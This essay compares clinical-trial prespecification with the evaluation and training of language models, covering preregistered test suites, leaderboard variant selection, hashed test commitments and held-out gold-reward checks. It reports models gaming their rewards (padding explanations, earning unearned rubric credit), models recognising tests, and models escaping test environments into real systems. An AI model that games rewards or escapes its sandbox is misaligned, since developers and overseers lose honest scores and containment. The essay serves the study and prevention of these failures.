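Keeping the endpoint secret would do little to stop a company from exploiting it. The company designs the trial and has to know what it is measuring, so secrecy would mainly stop outsiders from checking whether it had switched endpoints. It makes more sense to publish an endpoint that is hard to improve without helping patients. Everyone involved in CAST knew that the trial would count deaths, but nobody could use that knowledge to make flecainide look safe.

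The drug's molecule stays the same during the trial, so it can't adapt to the endpoint. Patients who wear a sensor may walk more because they know someone is counting, and their doctors may encourage them, but if the blinding holds, this happens about equally in both groups and largely cancels out. All the optimization against the proxy took place earlier, when the company or the investigators picked the drug. They may have had only a few to pick from, as in the CAST pilot study, which compared four drugs.

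A language model in training changes in response to its score, whether a high score reflects a good output or a mistake by the grader. Researchers who track true quality alongside the training reward have seen the two diverge. Keeping the grader's rules private wouldn't stop this, because the scores alone carry enough information to push the model towards the grader's mistakes.

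## Fixing the evaluation suite before a model is trained

Before releasing a language model, a developer runs an evaluation suite, a collection of tests of the model's abilities and behavior. The scores help the developer decide whether to release the model, and customers and regulators read them too. Unlike the training reward, which developers use to shape the model, evaluation scores are only supposed to describe it. But a developer can choose the flattering scores to advertise, just as a drug company can with its trial endpoints, so it makes sense to look for a counterpart in model evaluation to each part of a clinical trial, although some parts match poorly.

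| In a trial | In machine learning | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Primary endpoint | One score, or a small declared set, that decides whether the model passes | Good, if the developer ranks its scores at all |
| Statistical analysis plan | An evaluation plan that covers the test items, the grader and the scoring | Good. Much of the plan can be code that others can rerun |
| Registry | A dated public record of the plan | Poor. Publishing the test items can put them into training data |
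| Blinding | Hiding from the grader which model wrote an answer | Poor. The model may still recognise that it is taking a test |
| Database lock | A frozen checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in its training) and its stored answers | Poor. The developer can generate new answers the same afternoon |
| Amendment | A dated change to the plan, with reasons | Partial. The developer has often seen results from similar models by then |

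It is much easier to hide a model's identity from the grader than to hide the test from the model. In *AEGIX PULSE*, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) tested their company's own content-writing system and hid which system wrote each text by removing the labels and shuffling the order. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. If a developer freezes a suite to compare models over several years, the suite may end up measuring how models behave when they recognise a test. The scores can still be useful. OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, but models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

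A database lock is less effective for a model evaluation than for a clinical trial. The lung trial has only one set of recordings, covering sixteen weeks, so locking it fixes the data the analysts can use. A model developer that dislikes a score can reword the prompts and run the test again, so its plan also has to limit the number of runs.

### What an evaluation plan must fix

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new chatbot rarely helps with romance scams. It prepares 200 scenarios in which a second AI model plays a user who starts with innocent questions and gradually reveals the scheme. The plan has to settle at least eight things:

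| To fix | What stays open otherwise |
|---|---|
| Items | Which 200 scenarios count, and whether faulty ones can go |
| Prompts | The exact wording, including the chatbot's standing instructions |
| Tools | Whether the model can search the web or run code |
| Attempts | How many tries each scenario gets, and how to combine them |
| Grader | Who or what judges the answers, with which instructions and in which version |
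| Failed runs | What to do about timeouts and unreadable answers |
| Checkpoint | Which saved copy of the model the score describes |
| Pass mark | Which score would count as a failure |

Some of these choices seem minor but can change the result greatly. Suppose the chatbot gives harmful help in 4% of single attempts, the attempts are independent, and the developer runs each scenario five times. Averaging the attempts gives a failure rate of 4%. If one harmful attempt is enough to fail a scenario, the rate is 18%. If all five attempts must be harmful, the rate is practically zero.

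The way a developer counts failed runs can change the reported rate of harm. If 20 of 200 runs time out and 9 of the other 180 are harmful, the developer can drop the timeouts and report 5%, count them as safe and report 4.5%, or count them as harmful and report 14.5%. Timeouts aren't necessarily random, since long conversations may be more likely both to time out and to turn harmful.

The choice of checkpoint can matter even more. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a very small language model that learned to follow "Sue cried because" with "she". It scored 0.94 on new examples of this kind at step 925 of training and close to zero by step 3,500, although the training data still contained the evidence for the rule. Anyone free to choose the checkpoint afterwards could have reported either number. (Larger models may be steadier. In one family of public models, the collapse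 had disappeared by 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards.)

Developers often don't specify the pass mark. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the safety tests for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model hadn't reached the company's second threshold for biological risk, but asked what number would have reached it. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether the model could have failed the test.

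Developers' own advice now covers much of the table. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) notes that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company wants developers to prioritise three steps: defining before testing what they want to measure, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting the statistical uncertainty. It also recommends documenting the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

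The advice about graders addresses known faults. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's warning that AI graders may favour longer answers, or models from the company that made the grader. They may also rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even when harmful instructions follow. Anthropic's own rule is strict and clear, and fails a model for a whole conversation if it gives one inappropriate reply.

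Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying for grants, suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single questions, with several attempts at each. The 200 romance-scam scenarios are twice the first figure. But if 8 of the 200 end badly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 8%, so the developer couldn't honestly claim an improvement over a predecessor that failed 6% of the time.

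A developer that followed all this would have most of a prespecified evaluation. It would still need to prove to outsiders that it wrote the definitions before it had the scores, and promise to report the scores even if they were disappointing.

Zhao and colleagues went further than most by fixing their dataset of 96 writing tasks, the grader's prompt, the scoring rules and the stopping rules before the formal run, and by keeping every failed attempt. Giving the system a profile of the customer's brand raised the grader's score for consistency by 0.16 points on a five-point scale (adjusted p = 0.12). Giving it the original context when it revised a text raised a second score by 0.29 points (adjusted p = 0.24). They call these results encouraging, but neither is statistically significant. Human reviewers, who often disagreed with each other, did not consistently find effects in the same direction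 as the AI grader. Fixing a grader in advance prevents the company from switching to a more lenient one later, but it doesn't ensure that the grader's scores are accurate.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads anonymous answers from two models and picks the better one. A statistical model uses millions of these votes to compute a score for each AI model. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Companies advertise their models' rankings.

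In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site using records of 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Companies test unreleased models there under false names, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 battles themselves, including the models' answers about their own identity.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let some providers test many variants of a model privately, publish the best one's score and withdraw the others. Meta privately tested 27 variants in a single month before the release of Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten variants and publishing the best raised the expected score by about 100 points. Chatbot Arena also didn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

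Luck alone can't produce the simulated gain of 100 points. After 3,000 votes, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points, so picking the luckiest of ten identical models would add only about 10. Most of the gain must come from variants that voters really did prefer. The practice is therefore more like screening 100 drugs on one proxy than like the case of the analyst with ten summaries of the wrist-sensor data. The winner would probably keep much of its lead in a fresh round of voting, but readers still wouldn't know whether it was a better model or merely suited the voters' taste.

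Developers can exploit the site more directly by training on its data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) had received a combined 29.7%. In their experiments, increasing the data's share of the training mix from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of requests.

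The site's operators disputed the paper, replying that every provider was welcome to submit more models and that there was no sense in showing scores for unreleased models the public couldn't try. The first reply addresses fairness between companies, which was a large part of the complaint, but it doesn't help readers interpret the scores. If every company tested 27 variants, every published score would be the best of 27. The second reply is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, but a reader who wants to interpret the winner's score needs to know how many other variants were tested.

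Several members of the team work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the project began when they suspected that the site was showing one of those models to too few visitors. Their main proposal is sound whatever their motive. They want the site to publish every result permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit private testing to a fixed number of variants at a time, such as three. Trial registries likewise keep the entries for failed studies alongside those for successful ones.

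### Registering before the next model exists

A public record of every test would expose this sort of selection, but many experiments with language models don't involve a leaderboard. Researchers increasingly use the models to measure things, for instance to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after some treatment. The answers can change with the wording of the prompt and with the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. A researcher can try combinations of the two until one gives a statistically significant result, a practice known as p-hacking.

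Ordinary registration is weak protection here. A drug company can't see week sixteen before it happens, whereas a researcher can run the entire experiment in private on an existing model and then "preregister" the version that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose using a model that doesn't exist yet. Their procedure has four steps:

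1. **Pilot.** Settle the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. **Preregistration.** Record the whole plan with a date, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. **Confirmatory run.** Carry out the plan on the first eligible model to come out afterwards.
4. **Follow-up.** Repeat it on later models to see whether the result lasts.

The eligibility rule must be clear enough for an outsider to tell whether any new model qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming families of models and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of unusable answers. The plan should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family.

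The team tested the idea on two tasks with nothing to find. In one, models classified each of 100 peer reviews as written by a human or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots, so presumably none were written by AI. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The diarists had received no treatment, so models should have chosen the second day about half the time. The team ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

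In the review task, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) failed on the next model to come out. In the diary task, 32 of 44 (72.7%) failed. The team then followed its own procedure and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026. Six days later Grok 4.20 appeared. Of the seven hacks that had worked on GPT 5.4, the model before it, six failed on Grok. (GPT 5.4 had come out so recently that the registration didn't list it among the pilot models. Starting from GPT 5.3, which was older, would have given five failures out of five.)

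These rates need to be compared with a base rate, because a hack can also fail to carry over if it was a fluke in the first place. In the diary task, about 24% of all usable results crossed the 53% line, compared with 27% on the next model after a hack. A combination that produced a hack on one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next. Among the reviews, hacks carried over more often than the base rate would predict, at 26% against about 12%.

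For the diaries, then, the next model seems to work much as a fresh sample of patients does in a second trial. That favors the method, but a false-positive rate of about a quarter is still five times the usual 5%. The low threshold explains much of this, since a model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach 53% nearly a third of the time. A conventional test at the 5% level would require 59%, which only two results in the diary task reached. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a strong hack would fare, meaning one that worked on today's models by a wide margin.

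A cunning researcher could register the combination with the largest effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. The procedure still stopped at least 60% of such hacks, and at least half when the researcher used models from only one company, although some of the single-company comparisons rest on very few cases. It also detected real effects about as reliably as a repeat on the same model. Researchers would have waited a median of ten days for the next model release.

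Waiting for a newer model is not enough without registration. Four of the six models released after the registration were vulnerable to at least one of the 11 combinations, so a researcher free to search would usually have found one. Researchers in any field can still get around registration by privately registering dozens of versions and showing only the one that worked. AsPredicted, the registry the team used, blocks near-duplicates, and another registry, OSF, makes entries public after an embargo. It is still unknown how well the procedure works beyond two-way choices and simple percentages.

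A developer could use the same procedure for its own safety tests by registering the suite before it trains the next model. This would stop the developer from choosing the test after seeing the scores, but it would also give the training team an exact target. Unlike Thomas and colleagues, who had no say in how xAI trained Grok 4.20, a developer can train its model, deliberately or not, to do well on the registered test.

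### Committing to a test without publishing it

Unlike a trial endpoint, a test for language models can be spoiled by publication, because the models learn from text collected largely from the web. A published test can end up in the training data, and a later model can answer correctly by recognising the questions. Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommends new and varied test data for this reason. A developer that wants its evaluation to be binding and uncontaminated has to prove that it fixed the test before training, while keeping the contents secret. There are several ways to do this, and they prove different things.

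The simplest way to fix an evaluation suite before training is to publish a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. The developer computes the hash of a file containing all the items, the grader's instructions and the pass mark, and posts it publicly before training starts. After the evaluation, the developer shows the file to an auditor or releases it to everyone. If the file's hash matches the posted one, that proves the file has not changed since the hash was posted.

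The file should include a long random string. Without one, an outsider could recover a short secret by guessing. If the file held only a pass mark in whole percentages, a computer could hash and compare all 101 possibilities almost instantly.

A developer could train on the test and still produce a matching hash, because it had the file all along. It could also post hashes for twenty suites, run them all and reveal only the one with the best score. To rule that out, it has to number the hashes and account for every one, as it would for trials in a registry.

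Dated code tags suit plans that will change. Version-control systems store each version of a programmer's code with a date, and a tag is a permanent label for one version. Li and Sreedhar recorded their thresholds and predictions this way before reading the relevant data. They recorded later changes as dated amendments and reported the predictions that failed, including one that missed by 0.008. The history shows readers what changed and in what order, which a single hash can't do. But the dates come from the programmer's own computer, and someone determined to cheat can rewrite them. They become good evidence once an outside service has stored a copy of the history.

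Neither method keeps the test away from the people who train the model. That requires an outside custodian, who writes the items or takes charge of them, runs the finished model and reports the score. If the custodian is honest and careful, this shows that the developer couldn't have trained on the test. It is the strongest of these guarantees, but also the one that depends most on trust.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise in how tests go wrong and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. These conditions would suit a custodian too. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access like an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's reason is that it can't publish all the evidence itself, because some is commercially sensitive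 or could help people do harm. This arrangement is wider than custody, since it lets outsiders examine the company's own evidence as well as run tests, but it responds to the same conflict between openness and secrecy.

Custody has a practical hole. Most leading models run on their developers' computers, so the custodian has to send the questions there in order to ask them. Chatbot Arena's data reached companies by much the same route. The developer can promise not to keep the questions or let the custodian run a copy of the model on its own machines, and the custodian can retire items after use. (Asking the same questions of one model after another brings further problems, even if nobody ever sees them.)

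The model can also come across the answers during the test. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require searching the web. After publishing the results, Anthropic flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the published score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. During 2026, models under test at several companies also escaped their test environments and got into real computer systems, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describe. A plan that specifies the model's tools therefore also needs to specify which parts of the internet the model can reach, and someone has to read the logs to check that it stayed within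 those limits.

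## Checking a trained reward against a signal kept out of training

An evaluation suite usually measures a model after training, when the model may have been exploiting its training reward for a long time. The final score can't show when that began, but a developer can find out by running a better check during training. The model trains on an easily computed reward as usual. The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, has it answer a set of prompts, and scores the answers with both the training reward and a gold-standard check that has no influence on training. If both scores rise, the model is probably improving. If the training reward keeps rising while the gold-standard score stalls or falls, the model has found something that raises the first score but not the second.

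The lung-drug company could do much the same by giving patients a breathlessness questionnaire every fortnight while they wear the sensor.

### Where gold reward peaks

The design goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who studied how far one can safely optimize against a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The study needed too many ratings to use human judges, which are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model instead. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

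They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the model itself never changes. In reinforcement learning, it does. For both methods, the team measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-*n* it depends only on *n* (the logarithm is natural):

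KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward *R* followed two curves:

- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *R* is the gain over the starting model, in standard deviations of the gold score. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

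With α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-*n* (illustrative values, not fitted ones), gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β = 2.5, where it equals α²/4β = 1.25. The KL divergence there is 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 gives *d* = 3.16 and a gold reward of 1.16. So the developer would generate more than 40 times as many answers and get one with a higher proxy score but a slightly lower gold reward. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

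The team chose the best-of-*n* formula when it had data only up to *n* = 1,000, and then extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000. The curve predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a good fit to data the team already had.

One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, one of the proxies scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Out of 100, the same proxy scored a sentence about tornadoes highest, at 0.90, and the gold model scored it at −0.34. Results for single questions vary erratically like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

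Chance error in the proxy can't explain why gold reward falls. With normally distributed errors, as in the arithmetic of the 100 drugs, a larger search still finds something better. Gao and colleagues make the same argument, and attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any the proxy learned from. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain this in detail in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model typically learns from the starting model's answers, and training moves the language model away from those answers from the first update. Even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers wouldn't fix this, because the reward model would still make the compromise that best fits answers the language model no longer writes.

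### What later work has changed

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more data raised the gold score, but they found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With *M* comparisons to train the proxy and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the achievable gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. They tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The prediction fitted well, although for the smallest proxy they couldn't distinguish it from linear growth in log *M*.

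Peak gold reward grows slowly with data. If it were simply proportional to the square root of log *M*, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40%. The formula also gives developers a rule of thumb for letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. They risk optimizing the proxy's mistakes if they allow more divergence than that, and they forgo real improvement if they allow less.

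The way to pick a proxy also changes, because the grader that agrees most often with the gold standard on a fixed set of examples may not be the best one to train against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of AI judge to compare short stories, one that reasons before its verdict and one that gives only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on stories written by people. But when the team used the judges to train writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, training with a reasoning judge that had 79% accuracy produced a better writing model than training with a later version of the same judge that had 82%.

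The timing of the peak varied too. An 8-billion-parameter writer under a small reasoning judge peaked around step 130 and then declined, while the same writer under a verdict-only judge was still near its best when the records ended at step 460. A developer therefore can't take a safe number of training steps from another paper.

Researchers now also use held-out gold rewards to compare training methods. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) reports a peak gold reward of 1.43 for its method, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard ones. A developer without a gold reward wouldn't know where on each curve the peak was.

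### A rubric and two graders

For questions with no single right answer, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. An AI grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share it marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions, using a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. For evaluation only, a panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training grader's came from the grader.

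Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and counted the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% at first, 65% by the end | 63% at first, 75% by the end |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Since a rejection had to be unanimous, these are probably underestimates. Part of the rise could have occurred because genuine improvements were running out, leaving a larger share of mistakes among the new credits. But the weak grader's reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, so the model was gaining credit it hadn't earned. Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, were consistent with this. The medical model trained with the weak grader peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one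 trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

The grader wrongly credited answers that met only one half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without stating it, or were merely on the right topic. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

The panel also missed some faults, because it used the same rubrics as training. For the medical model trained with the strong grader, the panel's three models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and very little penalised padding or error.

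### Tests that pass wrong programs

A program can pass three tests and still be wrong, so the reward can be wrong even on programming tasks, which seem safer because the grader runs the code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how much harm this does. Two groups of runs used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, 250 tasks, five random seeds and 400 training steps. Only the tests that determined the reward differed. One group used each task's original tests, about three per task, and the other used a later set of about 105 automatically generated tests.

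The runs with the original, leaky tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward. Zhang then gave both groups 292 new tasks and scored them with the larger kind of test set. The runs with the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher. The registered question was whether leaky tests lowered the score by less than 1.5 points, a margin set before any pilot data. The upper confidence bound was 0.75 points, so the leak inflated the reward without measurably lowering the model's performance on new tasks.

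A false pass here means a program that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Zhang audited all 2,821 false passes that had earned a reward in these runs and found that 47.57% were wrong code. Most of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty, because a test used an input the task didn't allow, or because the program ran out of time. The estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 36% to 61%, and the study labels it exploratory. It was 69% under the first set of rules and fell as Zhang added more rules for excusing programs. A developer who treated every disagreement between the two test sets as cheating would have roughly doubled the true count.

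The paper reports the problems that led to changes in its registration. An early check on the method for labelling wrong code was void because 8 of 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the tests, and its replacement also failed. Zhang then switched from samples to a full audit, and required any future check to have a published calculation showing that a sound method would have at least an 80% chance of passing. Zhang made these changes before any outcome results existed, so they couldn't have favoured a particular answer.

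Zhang's study also offers a check to run before training. Zhang had the untrained model attempt each task 16 times and counted how often a program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts were a good predictor of which tasks would later reward false passes (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the problem.

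### Seven faulty graders and an exact answer

The gold standard could be wrong in both of these experiments, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where it can't be. A model has to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. The decision depends on ten features of the request, such as the user's role and the destination. These have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features settled the decision. The true score, from 0 to 1, is high when the model cites the features that mattered and no others.

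The team took a 4-billion-parameter model with a true score of 0.73 and trained it for 150 steps against the exact grader or one of seven faulty ones. The exact grader scored every answer in every run. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two random seeds.

| Grader used for training | Grader's own score at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.91 |
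| Checks that the cited features suffice, ignores extra ones | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks that nothing is missing, ignores extra ones | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Checks only the decision, ignores the reasons | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature at random 15% of the time | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Can't tell certain similar features apart | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.88, 0.84 |
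| A language model reads the explanation | 1.00 | 0.87 |

With the two graders that ignored extra features, the model learned to pad its explanations, citing seven or eight features where about three would do. On fresh test cases, the first of these graders gave a score of 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The grader that checked only the decision soon gave every answer full marks, which left the model almost nothing to learn from. The graders with the outdated policy and the blurred features did little harm. They got the level of the scores wrong but mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones.

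At a rate of 15% per feature, which puts at least one misreading in about 80% of explanations, random errors did about as much damage as padding. They did little at 5%. But the noisy grader's own score was low, so the developer would have known something was wrong. Four graders ended at or near a perfect 1.00, with true scores from 0.64 to 0.87, and the developer could not have used the training reward to tell which was which.

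An audit before training did better. The team showed each grader pairs of explanations of known quality, counted how often it preferred the worse one, and recorded whether it tended to score too high or too low. For the same rate of ranking mistakes, graders that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage. When the team repeated the work with other software and models, the padding grader reduced the true score in all ten runs, clearly in seven. But the reductions were between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and the team's preregistered attempts to explain the difference failed. The audit seems reasonable for identifying dangerous graders, but not for estimating how much damage they will do.

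### Why the results differ

These experiments seem to disagree about whether a faulty grader matters, and the direction of the grader's errors explains some of the disagreement. Zhang cites work by Plesner and colleagues, who found that training tolerates random mistakes in up to 15% of pass-or-fail verdicts, since mistakes in both directions average out over many attempts. Errors that always favour the same bad answer don't average out. But leaky tests produce this kind of error and did almost no harm, so direction is only part of the explanation.

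It probably matters more whether the model can learn a trick that works everywhere. Citing every feature raises the score on any access-control question, and covering half of a two-part criterion works for all sorts of medical questions. The false passes had no such pattern, so training had little to generalise from. In the largest group of wrong programs from a single task, all 55 were different, and the untrained model was already writing programs that failed in the same ways.

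The training method helps to explain this. In all three experiments, the model wrote several answers to the same prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. If a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they get equal credit, so training favours neither over the other. All the credit went to wrong code only when every passing program in a group was wrong, which happened in 12 to 14% of the groups with at least one pass. However, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training favours hacked answers over correct ones with the same reward. It also identifies cases where no information available during training can distinguish the two, so only an outside check would help.

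Model size made little difference when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak grader. At both 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Skill may matter among less capable models. One model that Arunkumar and colleagues trained showed clear damage from the padding grader only after they gave it a better start.

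Longer training doesn't explain the difference either, at least at this scale. The medical model was getting worse within 450 steps, while Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps and saw no increase in false passes. But for one of those two models, the statistical test had a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise. All these models are also far smaller than the ones companies now sell, and a more capable model might find a general trick for exploiting leaky tests that a small one can't.

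### What the gold signal must satisfy

The gap between the training reward and the gold signal is informative only if their errors are largely independent, as the 100-drug calculation showed. In the rubric experiment, the panel caught the weak grader's careless mistakes but missed the padding because it used the same rubric. A developer should therefore ask what the two signals have in common, such as training data, instructions, model family or the people who wrote the criteria. Using a bigger model for the gold signal doesn't remove these overlaps.

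The gold signal also has to score the model's current outputs. Raychev and colleagues showed that a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of stories reveals little about what it will teach a model. If running the gold-standard check on every output is impractical, a random sample of the answers the training reward has scored is enough. Picking out the interesting answers would bring back the choice that prespecification removes. New prompts are worth testing as well, because results on them can differ from results on the training tasks. The model with leaky tests earned reward for wrong programs on its training tasks, but it was about as capable as the other model on new tasks.

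Finally, the developer needs to write a stopping rule before the run. The rule should specify how often to compare the scores, how many outputs to use, how large a fall in the gold score counts, and how the team will respond to one. Without such a rule, a team that sees its training reward rising has a strong incentive to dismiss a fall in the gold score as noise. The heart trial CAST had a rule of this kind, a boundary for harm.

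The rule has to allow for noise. If people check 400 answers and about half pass, each gold score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so a rule that reacts to a 2-point fall will often stop a healthy run. Requiring a larger fall at two checks in a row would be safer. In the rubric runs with the weak grader, a rule of this sort could have ended training in time, whereas the training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a cheaper warning sign that needs no panel. They compared how likely the model was to give an answer with and without the rubric in front of it, and in every run that difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. (Using the gold score to choose the checkpoint, or training on it, makes it a target in turn.)

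### When the gold standard is a proxy too

An obvious objection is that the gold standard is usually another model, and so another proxy. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their riddle is a small example of such a mismatch. From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked a sentence about potholes that let in water and damage vehicles, and the gold model gave it 0.55, slightly more than it gave "A sponge".

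The story-writing experiment has the same weakness on a larger scale. The gold judge learned from Reddit votes, the smaller judges learned from the gold judge, and all of them came from one model family. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge to compare the best stories from the two kinds of training, the supposedly better kind won 42 of 80 comparisons, hardly more than the 40 expected by chance. In one setting that scored well with the gold judge, 94% of the stories began with the same line.

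A signal kept out of training can be useful without being perfect. If its score rises while the trained reward falls, or the reverse, at least one of them is inaccurate, and the developer has a reason to investigate. Agreement is much weaker evidence that both are accurate, since they may be wrong in the same way. A constant gap between the scores therefore shouldn't reassure anyone who doesn't know how both signals could fail together.

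Developers can also check the gold signal against people. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts and found that it agreed with them about as much as experts agree with one another. Such a check should include answers from late in training. The gold judge of stories matched readers' votes 79% of the time on stories written by people, but nobody knows how well it matched them on stories that all open with the same line. Developers can also read the cases that disagree with the gold standard, as Zhang did, and count how many are due to errors in the gold standard. Testing a grader on a task with an exact answer avoids the problem, but few tasks have exact answers the way access control does.

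Checking against human judgement doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can reward appearances too. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. More viewers watching the same video would have made the same mistake, but checking whether the ball left the table would have avoided it.

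## How often a held-out check can be used

A gold-standard check loses value with use, even if it measures exactly the right thing. Developers use a held-out score to decide when to stop a run, which checkpoint to keep or how to change the training data. Each decision carries a little information about the held-out items into the model. After enough decisions, the score partly reflects how well the model suits those particular items.

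Suppose a training run produces 20 equally good checkpoints, each of which would pass half of all possible items. The developer scores them on the same 500 held-out items, so each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean. If the checkpoints' errors are independent, the top scorer therefore gets about 54.2%, a gain of 4.2 points, despite being no better than the rest. Checkpoints from one run tend to pass and fail the same items, which reduces this false gain. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the gain is about 1.9 points.

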